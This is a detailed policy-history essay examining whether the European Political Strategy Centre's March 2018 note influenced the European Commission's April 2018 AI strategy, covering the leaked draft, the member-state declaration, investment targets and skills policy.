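# The European Political Strategy Centre and the European Commission's AI strategy of April 2018

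## How the Commission came to write an AI strategy, 2017 to March 2018

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, adopted the EU's first strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. The strategy aims to raise investment in AI and spread its use across the economy, to prepare workers and schools for the changes AI will bring, and to give the technology an ethical and legal framework. About four weeks earlier, the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), the Commission's in-house think tank, had published a strategic note, "The Age of Artificial Intelligence: Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric ...".

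It is unclear how much the EPSC's note shaped the Commission's strategy. The two texts came out of one institution within a month, and their subjects overlap a good deal. According to the summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the EPSC wanted a better environment for AI in Europe, more people with the right skills, and machines that serve human ends, and the strategy has something on each. But a draft of the strategy leaked in March, probably some days before the note came out, and it already had the three parts of the final text. The Commission also mentions the note only once, in a footnote. How much influence the note had depends partly on how the Commission writes such papers and partly on what others had already asked it to write.

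### What a communication is and who writes it

The strategy is a "communication", the Commission's usual form for a policy statement. In a communication, the Commission describes a problem and announces what it means to do, which may include spending, guidance, further studies or a later legislative proposal. A communication is not a law, so it creates no rights or duties for companies or citizens, and neither the Parliament nor the member states have to approve it. Governments and lobbyists read communications closely because they may lead to a legislative proposal. SAPEA's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a policy history by a network of European academies, points out that only the Commission can initiate EU legislation.

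One Commission department, called a directorate-general, takes the lead and writes the draft. For digital policy that is DG CONNECT, which in 2018 worked under Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, with Andrus Ansip, the vice-president for the digital single market, coordinating. The lead department then sends its draft to the other departments concerned, a step known as the interservice consultation. The Legal Service and the Secretariat-General, which works for the president, routinely take part. A paper on AI also concerns the departments for research, industry, employment and justice. Each department can agree, comment or object. The lead department revises the text, the commissioners' private offices negotiate any remaining disputes, and the commissioners adopt the result collectively.

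Many people handle a draft in the weeks before adoption, which is one reason drafts leak. It also means that officials at an in-house think tank reporting to the president can comment on a text, or talk to the people writing it, without leaving a public record.

### The requests of 2017

The earliest formal request came from the European Parliament, in its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The resolution starts from a gap in liability law. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Members thought this would not work for robots that learn from their own experience, because such a robot can cause harm that nobody could have foreseen and that nobody can trace to a particular person. They wanted the Commission to propose a directive on the subject.

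Members also wanted a common definition of "smart autonomous robots", a register for the advanced ones, and a "black box" in each advanced robot to record the logic behind its decisions. They called for more research funding, drew up a charter with a code of conduct for robotics engineers, and asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. The recitals also covered jobs and schooling, on the view that automation would hit lower-skilled work hardest. Sources differ on the vote count. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, while the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* file gives 451, 138 and 20.

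Most people remember the resolution for its proposal that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". More than 200 researchers, industry leaders and specialists in law and ethics signed an open letter against it, according to Ulnicane (2022) in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission's reply matters more to the history of the strategy. The Commission need not do as Parliament asks, but EU Reporter noted that it must give its reasons if it refuses. In its reply, also from 2017, the Commission said it would develop a comprehensive AI strategy and evaluate existing legislation as part of it, according to Ulnicane. The Commission had therefore decided to have a strategy at least three months before the EPSC note.

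In May 2017 the Commission published a mid-term review of its Digital Single Market strategy, a programme for removing barriers to online business between member states. In the communication, the Commission later summed up the review's message on AI as the need to build on Europe's scientific and industrial strengths, and on its startups, so as to lead in AI technologies, platforms and applications. Commission officials were also holding seminars on AI policy by then. The report of an early seminar, which Ulnicane describes, surveyed initiatives in the United States, China, Japan, Britain, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, and recorded a suggestion for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Officials were therefore already collecting foreign comparisons in 2017, and this is the topic on which the Commission cites the EPSC.

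Heads of government took up AI in the autumn. Estonia, then holding the rotating presidency of the Council (the body in which national ministers meet), hosted a Digital Summit in Tallinn on 29 September. In a report prepared for the summit, the consultancy McKinsey said that Europe was behind the United States and China. Ulnicane calls the report influential and finds that the main EU documents on AI that followed, including the April 2018 strategy, cite it. In the annex to its Coordinated Plan of December 2018, the European Commission wrote that AI had been high on the Council's agenda since the summit.

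Three weeks later, on 19 October, the European Council (2017), which brings together the national leaders, made the request that the Commission treated as its mandate. In its conclusions, it called for "a sense of urgency to address emerging trends" such as AI and blockchain, with a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. It invited the Commission "to put forward a European approach to artificial intelligence by early 2018". The Commission quoted this sentence in the communication but left out "by early 2018", a deadline that had arguably passed by late April.

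Officials at first expected the Commission to propose a law. The *Follow-up note to the European Council meeting of 19-20 October 2017* (2017), written on 24 October to go through the leaders' conclusions task by task, lists public consultations and an impact assessment by the Commission, with a view to "a legislative proposal on artificial intelligence and block chain technologies by early 2018". An impact assessment is the formal study of costs and options that normally comes before an EU law. In April the Commission instead delivered a communication and a working paper on liability for emerging digital technologies, as Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported. At some point in those six months the plan changed from a law to a strategy, which may have been the biggest decision anyone made about the document. The leak shows that this decision had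 been made by 22 March.

The leaders' list of October 2017 could also explain the strategy's structure. Alongside the passage on AI, the European Council asked for labour markets, training and education "fit for the digital age", and for "a determined R&D and investment effort". Investment, skills and ethical standards therefore appear within a page or two of each other in the text that the Commission took as its instructions. Parliament had covered the same three subjects in February. Anyone writing an EU strategy for AI at the start of 2018 would not have needed a think tank to suggest them.

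Visible work on the strategy began in March. On Friday 9 March the Commission opened a call for experts to form an advisory group, according to *Commission preparing a strategy for artificial intelligence* (2018), a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. This became the High-Level Expert Group, which later wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. Agence Europe also reported a statement of ethical principles for AI from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the Commission. In its April communication, the Commission acknowledged the European Group's work as a basis for the guidelines. The EPSC, another advisory body close to the president, also published on ethics in March.

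### The leaked draft

The evidence for the draft is a news report by Sophie Petitjean, Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* (2018). It is datelined Brussels, 22 March, and appeared in bulletin 11987 of 23 March. Petitjean worked from "a preliminary version leaked to the press".

The date of the EPSC note is less exact. On 28 March Delft Design for Values' *The Age of AI* (2018), a news item from a Dutch research institute, announced that the EPSC had "just published" it, which could mean as much as a week earlier. The leak probably came first and the note followed within days, but publication on 21 or 22 March remains possible. Even then, the drafters could hardly have read the note, planned a strategy around it and had their text leak within a day.

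Agence Europe listed three areas of work in the draft: stimulating the EU's technological and industrial capacity; tackling ethical and legal issues, including safety, liability, transparency and access to data; and responding to changes in the labour market while modernising education and training. Its report also gave budget figures and a timetable for work on ethics and liability. The Commission kept all three areas in the final text but moved the third, on socio-economic change, ahead of the second, on ethics and law. It also moved access to data from the legal area to the industrial one.

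| | Leaked draft, reported 22 March 2018 | Communication, 25 April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First part | Technological and industrial capacity | Technological and industrial capacity, uptake of AI, access to data |
| Second part | Ethics and law, including access to data | Socio-economic change |
| Third part | Labour markets, education and training | Ethics and law |

Both changes bring the strategy closer to the EPSC's note, but they are weak evidence that the note influenced it. The note also puts skills before ethics, but two topics would fall in the same order by chance half the time. According to the summary by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the note treats data as one of the ingredients of a good environment for AI, along with computing power and algorithms. However, Agence Europe had already reported that the Commission would present the strategy in a package with an initiative on the reuse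 of public sector information, which is reason enough to group data with industry.

The plan may be much older than the leak. Agence Europe's description of the three areas refers readers to its bulletin 11931, which, at five issues a week, would have appeared around the turn of the year. The reference might concern only the general subject, so it proves little about the structure, but it is consistent with the text having been in preparation all winter.

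### What would count as influence

Four kinds of evidence could connect the note to the strategy, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A citation is the easiest evidence to check. In footnote 12 of the communication, the Commission writes "See also" and gives the note's title. The footnote is attached to a sentence about how other developed economies have each taken their own approach to AI, and none of the Commission's proposals depends on that sentence. The citation shows that someone involved in the drafting knew of the note and thought it worth reading, but not that anyone changed the text because of it.

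A distinctive idea would be stronger evidence of the note's influence, provided that it appears in the note and the final text but not in the draft. It must also be absent from the requests of 2017, since the drafters could have taken it from there. One candidate is the claim that European values are good for business. According to the communication, the EU's approach to technology "creates a competitive edge". In PubAffairs Bruxelles's summary of the note, the link between digital prosperity and citizens' well-being is where Europe "can create a competitive edge for itself". The wording is close, but the phrase is common in Brussels, and members of Parliament had argued in 2017 that clear European rules would help European industry. Any such test is also limited because the public evidence for the draft is a journalist's summary of about a page. An idea missing from Petitjean's summary may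 well have been in the draft itself.

The ideas may also have passed between staff, if an EPSC official sat in on the drafting or a DG CONNECT official helped with the note. The record shows only a weaker link. On 18 April, a week before adoption, Mario Mariniello of the EPSC spoke at an event of the Brussels think tank Bruegel. According to Petitjean's *Breugel conference highlights artificial intelligence and potential and challenges to employment*, he said that Europe should create a support framework for AI and deal with social risks through "global quality standards". The EPSC was therefore arguing its case in public while the strategy was being completed, but there is no evidence in the report that Mariniello took part in the drafting.

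The best evidence would be testimony from those who wrote the strategy, or the Commission's own files: successive drafts, any EPSC comments on them, and the replies to the interservice consultation. These could show who proposed which sentence and when. Later scholarship is a poor substitute. Ulnicane's table of key EU documents on AI omits the note, but the table contains only formal texts of the institutions and one report by their appointed experts, so a think-tank paper would not have qualified even if the drafters had relied on it heavily.

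The leaked draft of the strategy came before the EPSC's note was published, so the published note cannot have given the strategy its three parts. But the EPSC was inside the Commission and could have influenced the draft earlier. Its staff must have been working on the note for some weeks before it appeared, and in that time they could have passed a manuscript to DG CONNECT, joined a meeting or commented on an early outline. The dates would be stronger evidence against influence by an outside think tank, since officials normally learn of an outsider's ideas when they are published. It is also possible that EPSC staff saw the strategy in draft and wrote their note to go with it, in which case any likeness between the two would be due to DG CONNECT's influence on the EPSC.

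## What the EPSC note of March 2018 argued

### An office that advised the president

Commission presidents have kept a small staff of policy thinkers since 1989, when Jacques Delors set up a Forward Studies Unit to look at long-term trends. His successors renamed and reorganised it several times. In November 2014 the new president, Jean-Claude Juncker, turned its latest version, the Bureau of European Policy Advisers, into the EPSC. In the founding document, the European Commission (2014) gave the EPSC six teams, none of which dealt specifically with digital technology: economics, social affairs, sustainable development, foreign affairs, institutional matters, and outreach and communication.

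Juncker chose Ann Mettler, co-founder of the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, to run the EPSC (Agence Europe, *Ann Mettler to be new EPSC head*, 2014). From May 2017 she had two deputies, Paweł Świeboda and former Romanian defence minister Mihnea Motoc (European Commission, *Commission appoints new Deputy Head of the European Political Strategy Centre*, 2017).

The EPSC reported directly to the president and advised him and the other commissioners on current initiatives and longer-term questions, according to EU Monitor's *European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC)*. It had no power to propose policy. Its 2018 budget of about €704,000 paid for conferences, papers and travel, according to the EPSC's *2018 Annual Activity Report* (2019).

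In that report the EPSC also explains how it judged its own work. It counted published papers as outreach, along with events and seminars, and counted briefings for the president's private office separately. Outreach was supposed to follow the Commission's calendar and prepare the ground for the adoption of a strategy or a package of proposals. Publishing a paper on AI a month before an AI strategy was therefore normal EPSC work, and the timing does not show that the strategy's drafters were waiting for the paper. As evidence that its private advice mattered, the EPSC cited "very positive regular feedback" received orally and in emails.

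An outside observer, Riekeles (2021), thought the EPSC had some influence. In *The von der Leyen Commission*, he wrote that Juncker's chief of staff, Martin Selmayr, had actively used it and the Commission's much larger Joint Research Centre to confront the leadership with new ideas. After Ursula von der Leyen succeeded Juncker in December 2019, her head of cabinet, Bjoern Seibert, closed the EPSC and replaced it with a smaller advisory service, I.D.E.A. Riekeles complained that I.D.E.A. was inward-looking and had no public organisation chart. But he was criticising von der Leyen's leadership, which may have made the old arrangement look better, and in his account of the EPSC he names no policy that it changed. I.D.E.A. also reports to the president, and its mandate, reproduced in AALEP's *I.D.E.A. THE EXECUTIVE THINK TANK OF THE EUROPEAN COMMISSION*, includes a team for digital policy, technology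 and innovation.

### The hearing of 27 March 2018

The EPSC's activity report gives the note's publication date as 27 March 2018, five days after Agence Europe reported on the leaked draft.

On the same day, the EPSC held a high-level hearing called "A European Union Strategy for Artificial Intelligence" and published highlights from it. The AI researcher Virginia Dignum took part, according to Delft Design for Values, where she was a board member. The institute described the hearing as connected to the note, but the EPSC must have finished writing the note before the participants spoke. The EPSC may have drawn instead on a briefing of 15 February, "Fostering the Power and Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the EU", held well before the leak. The note opens with a quotation from "the late Stephen Hawking", who died on 14 March, so someone was still editing it in mid-March.

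The published summary has no byline, so it is hard to establish who wrote the note. Two members of the EPSC's staff spoke about AI in public. Mario Mariniello called for global quality standards at the Bruegel event in April, and the note makes a matching recommendation. Michel Servoz appeared at an event of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, as the EPSC's senior adviser for robotics, AI and the future of European labour law. Either of them could have written the note, but their public appearances are weak evidence that they did.

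The activity report gives better evidence on whether the EPSC helped draft the strategy. In its list of contributions to new Commission initiatives, the EPSC claims a contribution to the communication on disinformation, which the Commission adopted on 26 April 2018, one day after the AI strategy. Under AI, however, it lists only the highlights of its own hearing. It describes the list as non-exhaustive, and elsewhere in the report it claims an "important contribution" to thinking about AI and competitiveness. Even so, the EPSC had good reason to mention any formal part in the Commission's first AI strategy when reporting on its year's work. It probably did not have one, though it may have given informal advice.

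### The race and the three ingredients

This section relies on the note's published summary, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted, and not on the full text. The summary contains no figures and only general recommendations.

The EPSC began with Hawking's remark that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. It thought that AI, used wisely, might help fight climate change, poverty and disease. In the wrong hands, AI could lead to "a downward spiral of totalitarianism and war" and endanger human survival. However, none of the recommendations in the summary deals directly with war or authoritarian governments. The EPSC soon turned to the more familiar worry that the United States and China were racing for global dominance in AI and Europe had not yet established its position. It wanted rapid deployment of AI in business and public administration, world-class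 research, and an international effort to build rules for AI based on European values.

European officials had been making this sort of case since the 1960s. Ulnicane (2022) recounts in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges* that fear of a technology gap has driven EU technology policy since then, with the United States, then Japan and lately China as the country ahead. Ulnicane also recalls the economist Paul Krugman's objection that countries do not compete as companies do. A company can lose its market to a rival, but a country can gain from advances made elsewhere, for instance when its hospitals buy a better diagnostic tool from abroad. This objection weakens the case for treating AI as a race but doesn't refute it, because a country that buys all its AI from abroad has less say in how the systems work.

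Under the note's first heading, "Build the environment", the EPSC named three ingredients of recent progress: more computing power, better algorithms and much more data. A machine-learning system needs a method for finding patterns, enough examples to find them in, and computers to process those examples. A shortage of any one limits the usefulness of the other two, which is presumably why the EPSC wanted action on all three at once, together with investment in skills and "appropriate safeguards". The European Commission gave the same three causes in the introduction to its communication, but this diagnosis was standard by 2018 and appeared in much of the literature on AI, so the match is not evidence that the Commission took it from the note.

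### Data protection as an advantage

The EPSC discussed Europe's difficulty with data under its second heading, on Europe's competitive advantage. EU law requires "data minimisation", which means that an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. This is a serious constraint on a company that wants to gather as much data as possible in case it later proves useful for training an AI system. The EPSC wrote that personal data "flows more freely" in China. In its communication, the Commission counted 800 million internet users and 1.4 billion mobile phone subscriptions there. Even AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which disapproved of China's data protection rules, accepted that they gave Chinese companies and researchers an advantage, if a "rather dubious" one.

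The EPSC accepted that strict privacy rules could look like a handicap but argued that they need not remain one. In the long run, it wrote, digital prosperity "will inevitably have to go hand in hand with citizens' well-being". Europe could therefore turn its already high standards for protecting citizens into a competitive edge.

Even if prosperity ultimately depends on well-being, it does not follow that European companies will outsell Chinese or American ones, and the summary offers no mechanism. The Commission supplied one in April, namely trust. It called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's new privacy law, a major step for building trust, which people and companies both need in the long term. On this view, customers will prefer AI products that they trust with their data, and will share more data with the companies that make them. This works only if customers can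 tell which products are trustworthy and care enough to give up some convenience or pay a higher price.

The EPSC also wanted Europe to shape global rules, which is another possible mechanism. If other countries adopt European standards, companies that already meet them have a head start. But foreign governments may prefer to let their own companies use data freely.

It is also unclear what the EPSC meant by "inevitably". If the sentence is a moral claim that prosperity *ought* to serve people's well-being, it is easy to accept but implies nothing about market share. If it is a forecast, it needs evidence that societies with weak privacy protection will eventually fall behind, and the summary contains none. Ulnicane found that AI policy documents commonly list economic and social aims side by side with no discussion of whether the two are compatible, though the EPSC at least asserted that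 they were.

The counterargument is that Europe has fallen behind while waiting for long-term benefits. Oomen (2021), in *Why the EU lacks behind China in AI*, says AI needs abundant data, innovative entrepreneurs, good scientists, a friendly policy environment and well-targeted funding. Oomen finds the EU weaker than China on most of these and says the Commission's strategy has a lot of rules on the use of data. An early lead in data may also sustain itself, since a better product attracts more users, who generate more data. The European alternatives may be gone by the time customers come to value privacy.

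It is hard to blame the GDPR for Europe's gap in AI investment, which existed before the regulation applied in May 2018. According to the communication, private investment in AI in Europe in 2016 was roughly a third of Asia's and a fifth of North America's. An older EU directive already restricted the use of personal data at that time, but Europe was further behind North America than behind Asia, so China's looser rules cannot be the whole explanation.

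Balland and Renda (2023) put more weight on Europe's divided markets. They give the example of iWiW, a Hungarian social network that started almost two years before Facebook and signed up about 4 million people, nearly every internet user in the country. It failed after Facebook arrived. Its problem was the small size of its market, which weaker privacy rules would not have changed. A common data protection law might even help, because it lets a company expand into other member states under one set of rules, as the Commission argued in April.

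Seven years later, supporters of the idea still described the advantage as a future one. MyData (2025), an advocacy group for people's control over their own data, wrote that its approach had "the potential" to turn rights-based regulation into a competitive advantage. Csernatoni (2025) warned that the EU's recent turn to deregulation could damage its credibility as a setter of norms, and called for more investment and European digital infrastructure as well as rules. Strict data protection probably did not cause Europe's lag in AI, but there is little sign that it has helped Europe catch up.

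This passage resembles the communication in more than the words "competitive edge". Both texts start from data protection, turn to the long run or the long term, and open the sentence about the edge with "This is where". The EPSC also used "competitive edge" in the title of a blockchain briefing in February and again on 18 April, a week before the strategy, in a briefing on how to reconcile the GDPR with AI. So many similarities in two sentences are unlikely to be a coincidence. The Commission may have copied from the note, but the EPSC could also have copied from the Commission's draft, or both could have used an earlier internal text.

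### Talent and concentrated power

The EPSC's third heading, on Europe's "talent base", covers two problems. Europe had too few AI specialists, and AI was likely to automate many existing tasks and jobs. Training more specialists helps with the shortage but does little for workers whose jobs are automated. The EPSC recommended a shift for workers in general towards interactive, cognitive and non-routine occupations, in which people deal with others or solve problems that follow no fixed procedure. It also wanted efficient social safety nets, and training for everyone.

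Under the last heading, "Prompt a human-centric approach", the EPSC wrote that an "augmented society", one in which people rely on AI in much of what they do, magnifies existing inequalities and imbalances of power. It thought this was serious because AI was becoming part of the infrastructure on which other economic and social activities depend. A company that controls such infrastructure can influence businesses and citizens who never chose to deal with it. The EPSC therefore wanted early action to set high and transparent quality standards, including at global level, and to monitor AI's effects on society continuously.

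The EPSC also called for an update of competition policy, the rules against cartels, harmful mergers and the abuse of a dominant position. This was more practical than most of its other suggestions, because the Commission enforces these rules itself and can fine companies that break them. AI can make the rules harder to apply. For example, authorities often treat higher prices as a sign of harm, but many digital services are free to users, and a company's strength may come from data its rivals cannot obtain. The summary does not specify which rules the EPSC wanted to change, or what the "new measures" alongside them would be.

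Many others shared the concern about concentrated power. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues studied 49 AI policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, think tanks, consultancies and others in the EU and the United States. They found that concentrated power was one of the important concerns in these documents. In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had already complained that five technology companies controlled the vast majority of AI development. The Commission's drafters could have read the same warning in many places before the EPSC published its note.

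## The April 2018 declaration and the investment targets

On 10 April 2018, two weeks before the Commission adopted its AI strategy, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, at the Commission's Digital Day conference in Brussels. The Commission needed member states' support mainly because the strategy included an investment target that it could not fund alone.

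### What the governments signed

The signatories agreed to "consider" giving AI priority in their research and innovation funding. They also agreed to cooperate on strengthening research centres, release more public sector data, and help build a network of Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres where companies can get advice on new technology and test it. They agreed to exchange views on ethics, law and the labour market, and promised to assess progress regularly. The declaration contains no sums or deadlines.

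The declaration was not binding. Djeffal (2018) described it as an informal agreement in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way*, and the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls the signing a "voluntary and participatory process". A government that signed could have considered the matter and spent nothing without breaking its commitment.

Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania did not sign on the day. A Commission official attributed the absence of Cyprus, Greece and Romania to procedure rather than opposition, according to Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence*. The official was probably right, since all three joined in May. Croatia followed in July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

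The declaration already has the communication's three parts in the same order, with access to public sector data in the industrial part. So the two changes that brought the leaked draft closer to the EPSC's note, moving ethics to the end and data to the industrial part, were in an official text by 10 April, only two weeks after the note came out. Since 25 governments had to agree on the wording, work on the declaration probably began before the note appeared, which makes it less likely that the note prompted either change.

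The order may not have mattered much to anyone. On the day of the signing, Commissioner Mariya Gabriel still listed ethics before jobs, as the leaked draft had. Mounir Mahjoubi, the French minister for digital affairs, had called access to data a priority for the EU and said that "there is no artificial intelligence without data".

Gabriel also said the signing confirmed that the Commission's three areas "correspond to the expectations of the member states and citizens". But Agence Europe's *European Digital Day* (2018) reports that the Commission had agreed with Bulgaria, which then held the Council presidency, to encourage cooperation on AI at the event, and that it expected governments to make commitments there. The three areas were already in the leaked draft by 22 March. The governments were probably endorsing a plan that the Commission had put to them, so their declaration is poor evidence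 of what they would have asked for unprompted.

In the communication, the European Commission called the declaration a "strong political endorsement" and used it as the basis for a Coordinated Plan with the member states, which was meant to align and increase their investments. By December, it was telling all member states to adopt national AI strategies "in line with their intentions expressed in" the declaration. This overstated the text, in which they had agreed only to review and modernise national policies "where needed". The Commission encouraged them to have strategies in place by mid-2019. Nineteen had adopted one by April 2021, according to the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021), and the European Court of Auditors (2024) still counted four countries without one.

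### How the Commission arrived at €20 billion

The Commission started from an estimate that companies and public bodies in the EU had invested €4-5 billion in AI research and development in 2017. It based this estimate on its own research budget for information and communication technologies, of which about 13% had gone to AI since 2014, and assumed that governments and companies spent a similar share of their budgets in that field on AI. Companies accounted for about €4 billion of the total, which implies that they spent about €30 billion on all research in information and communication technologies. But companies such as makers of telephone networks may not share the priorities of an EU research programme, so the estimate could be far off.

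The Commission planned to put around €1.5 billion into AI through Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, in the three years from 2018 to 2020, up from around €1.1 billion in the four years from 2014 to 2017. On these figures the annual average rises from €275 million to €500 million, or by about 80%, but the Commission gave the increase as around 70%, perhaps because it used unrounded figures. It expected another €2.5 billion from existing public-private partnerships in fields such as robotics and big data.

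The Commission wrote that total investment would grow to around €7 billion a year if member states and other companies made "similar investment efforts". It did not show how it reached this figure, but a 70% increase on €4 billion, the lower end of the baseline, gives €6.8 billion. Three years at €7 billion a year add up to €21 billion, which explains the target of more than €20 billion by the end of 2020.

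The €20 billion target was less ambitious than it sounds. Without any growth, the EU would have invested €12-15 billion over the three years, so the target required only €5-8 billion more. Starting from the middle of the baseline, investment had to grow by about 21% a year to reach it. However, Horizon 2020 provided only €1.5 billion of this, or €4 billion with the partnerships. The other €16 billion had to come from companies and governments, and the governments had promised only to consider it.

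The Commission's target for the decade after 2020 was more than €20 billion *every year*, about three times the rate it hoped to reach by 2020. The two targets are easy to confuse because both use the figure of €20 billion, and because the Commission introduced the first as an increase in "this investment" just after giving a figure for a single year. The Commission later confused them itself in its factsheet *The pivotal role of research and innovation in artificial intelligence policy*, which gives the aim as "€20 billion per year by the end of 2020".

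The Commission also relaxed the annual target over time. In the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, it aimed to reach €20 billion a year "progressively" during the decade, and in the 2021 review "gradually". A steady rise from €7 billion in 2020 to €20 billion in 2030 would total about €140 billion. The auditors still describe the target as €20 billion in each year of the decade, which would total €200 billion.

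### The sums in the leaked draft

Agence Europe reported quite different sums from the leaked draft.

| | Leaked draft | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| EU money up to 2020 | €200 million a year through a public-private partnership; €250 million for research on societal challenges; €50 million for centres of excellence | Around €1.5 billion from Horizon 2020 over 2018-2020 |
| EU money after 2020 | €14 billion | No figure |
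| Public and private investment combined | No figure reported | More than €20 billion in total by the end of 2020, then more than €20 billion a year |

It is unclear whether the two smaller amounts in the draft came on top of the €200 million a year. If they did, and if the annual sum covered three years, the draft's total was €900 million up to 2020, and the Commission raised it by about two-thirds within five weeks. Some of the increase may be money that Horizon 2020 would have spent on AI anyway but that the Commission had not counted in the draft.

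The leaked figure of €14 billion was not in the final text. The Commission was about to negotiate the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 with governments and Parliament, and it wrote that its investment target did not pre-empt any decision on that budget. EUbusiness reported that by December the Commission had proposed at least €1 billion a year for AI, or €7 billion over the seven years. This is half the leaked figure, but the €14 billion may have covered more, since it included help for small companies to adopt AI. Probably none of these figures came from the EPSC, whose published summary contains no sums of money.

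### McKinsey and footnote 12

The Commission based its comparison with other continents on a 2017 McKinsey paper, *10 imperatives for Europe in the age of AI and automation*. McKinsey put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4-3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5-9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1-18.6 billion in North America. The Commission also cited McKinsey to support its own baseline, calling the €4 billion for companies "consistent with recent findings". But that €4 billion covers only research and development in 2017, and it is at least a quarter more than McKinsey's 2016 figure for all private AI investment in Europe. The two figures are consistent only if investment was growing very fast, unless the Commission meant a different McKinsey figure.

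The communication refers to the EPSC's note only once, in footnote 12, which is in the same chapter on international competition. The note was reasonable to cite there because the EPSC, in a description reprinted by Delft Design for Values, wrote that the paper focused on how Europe could sharpen its competitive edge over economies such as the United States and China.

The placement suggests that the drafters saw the note as background reading on Europe's competitors. They cited McKinsey for the size of the gap three footnotes later. If they had taken a proposal on skills or quality standards from the EPSC, they might have cited the note beside that proposal, although officials do not always credit colleagues in the same institution. Someone could also have added a "see also" footnote in the last days before adoption without changing the strategy's text.

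Both texts name the same three causes of recent progress in AI, but this does not show a closer connection between them, because specialists would hardly have needed a think-tank paper to learn these causes. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* records that scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre named the same three at a workshop in May 2018.

### Whether the sums were too small

Some critics thought the Commission was asking for far too little. Rebecca Arcesati and three co-authors made this case in *Europe's AI strategy is no match for China's drive for global dominance*, published by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. They pointed out that the city of Tianjin was planning an AI fund of about €13 billion in public and private money, almost two-thirds of what the Commission hoped the entire EU would invest by the end of 2020. They also complained that two of the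 strategy's three parts were defensive, dealing with risks rather than opportunities.

Arcesati and her co-authors conceded that China's approach would waste vast resources and did not guarantee breakthroughs. The comparison also calls for caution because a planned fund may not be spent in full, and Chinese cities were trying to outdo each other with large announcements. The €1.5 billion from Horizon 2020 also excludes European governments' own spending. France had just announced €1.5 billion over five years, and Germany later committed €5 billion up to 2025.

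But the sums look small even by the Commission's own standard, that investment should be in line with the EU's economic weight and with "investments on other continents". At €7 billion a year, companies and governments in the EU would together have invested about as much as private investors in Asia did in 2016. Even €20 billion a year would have been only slightly above the top of McKinsey's range for North America in 2016. The comparison is rough because the Commission and McKinsey measured slightly different things, but the EU was aiming for levels that its competitors had already reached and would presumably exceed.

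### What happened to the targets

Total AI investment in the EU passed €20 billion by the end of 2020, if counted broadly. In estimates from the Joint Research Centre, Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski (2021), in *AI Watch*, put investment in 2019 at €7.9-9 billion, 39% more than in 2018, which implies roughly €6 billion for 2018. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, estimated €12.7-16 billion for 2020. The lower figures add up to about €26 billion over the three years.

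However, these researchers counted spending on skills, data, equipment, product design and organisational changes within companies as well as research and development. According to Dalla Benetta and colleagues, research and development made up only 10% of the total in 2019, or less than €1 billion. The Commission's estimate for 2017 was €4-5 billion. Spending is very unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths during an AI boom, so either the two estimates define AI research differently or the 2017 baseline was much too high. The Commission had set its target for research and development, and the Joint Research Centre's figures for that spending are far below €20 billion.

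Dalla Benetta and colleagues projected that investment would reach €22.4 billion in 2025 if it kept growing at a similar level. They seem to have meant a constant increase of a little over €2 billion a year, since growth of 39% a year would have produced a far higher figure. On this projection the EU would reach the annual target of €20 billion well before 2030, but again only on the broad definition.

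The EU's auditors found that the United States' lead over the EU in AI investment doubled between 2018 and 2020, to more than €10 billion, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *European Court of Auditors warns EU risks losing the AI race* (2024). heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* reported that they also criticised the EU's investment targets as vague and outdated. Spending on AI from the EU budget was €600 million less than planned because Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, started late, in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

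Investors worldwide put about €137 billion of venture capital into AI start-ups in 2024, and more than 90% of it went to the United States, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Start-ups in the EU received €9.15 billion. This is about three times McKinsey's figure for all private AI investment in Europe in 2016, but Europe has still fallen further behind.

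The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, adopted in October 2025, focuses on getting companies and public bodies to use AI. The Commission is mobilising around €1 billion for this from existing programmes, and wants organisations to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve. The auditors describe the EU's 2030 target as 75% of firms using AI, while the OECD describes it more loosely as 75% of businesses using digital technologies that include cloud services, data analytics and AI. In 2024, 13.5% of EU businesses used AI, up from about 8% a year earlier.

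## Jobs, ethics and law in the note and the communication

### Jobs and skills

The EPSC and the Commission largely agreed about jobs. The EPSC had asked for a shift to non-routine work, more AI specialists and social safety nets, according to the summary by PubAffairs Bruxelles. In the communication, the Commission named three challenges: giving everyone basic digital skills, helping workers whose jobs AI is likely to change or eliminate, and training more specialists while attracting others from abroad.

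They also had similar ideas about what people should learn. The Commission recommended skills that no machine could replace, such as critical thinking, creativity and management, which are roughly the skills that non-routine work requires. (The list looks less safe now than it did in 2018.)

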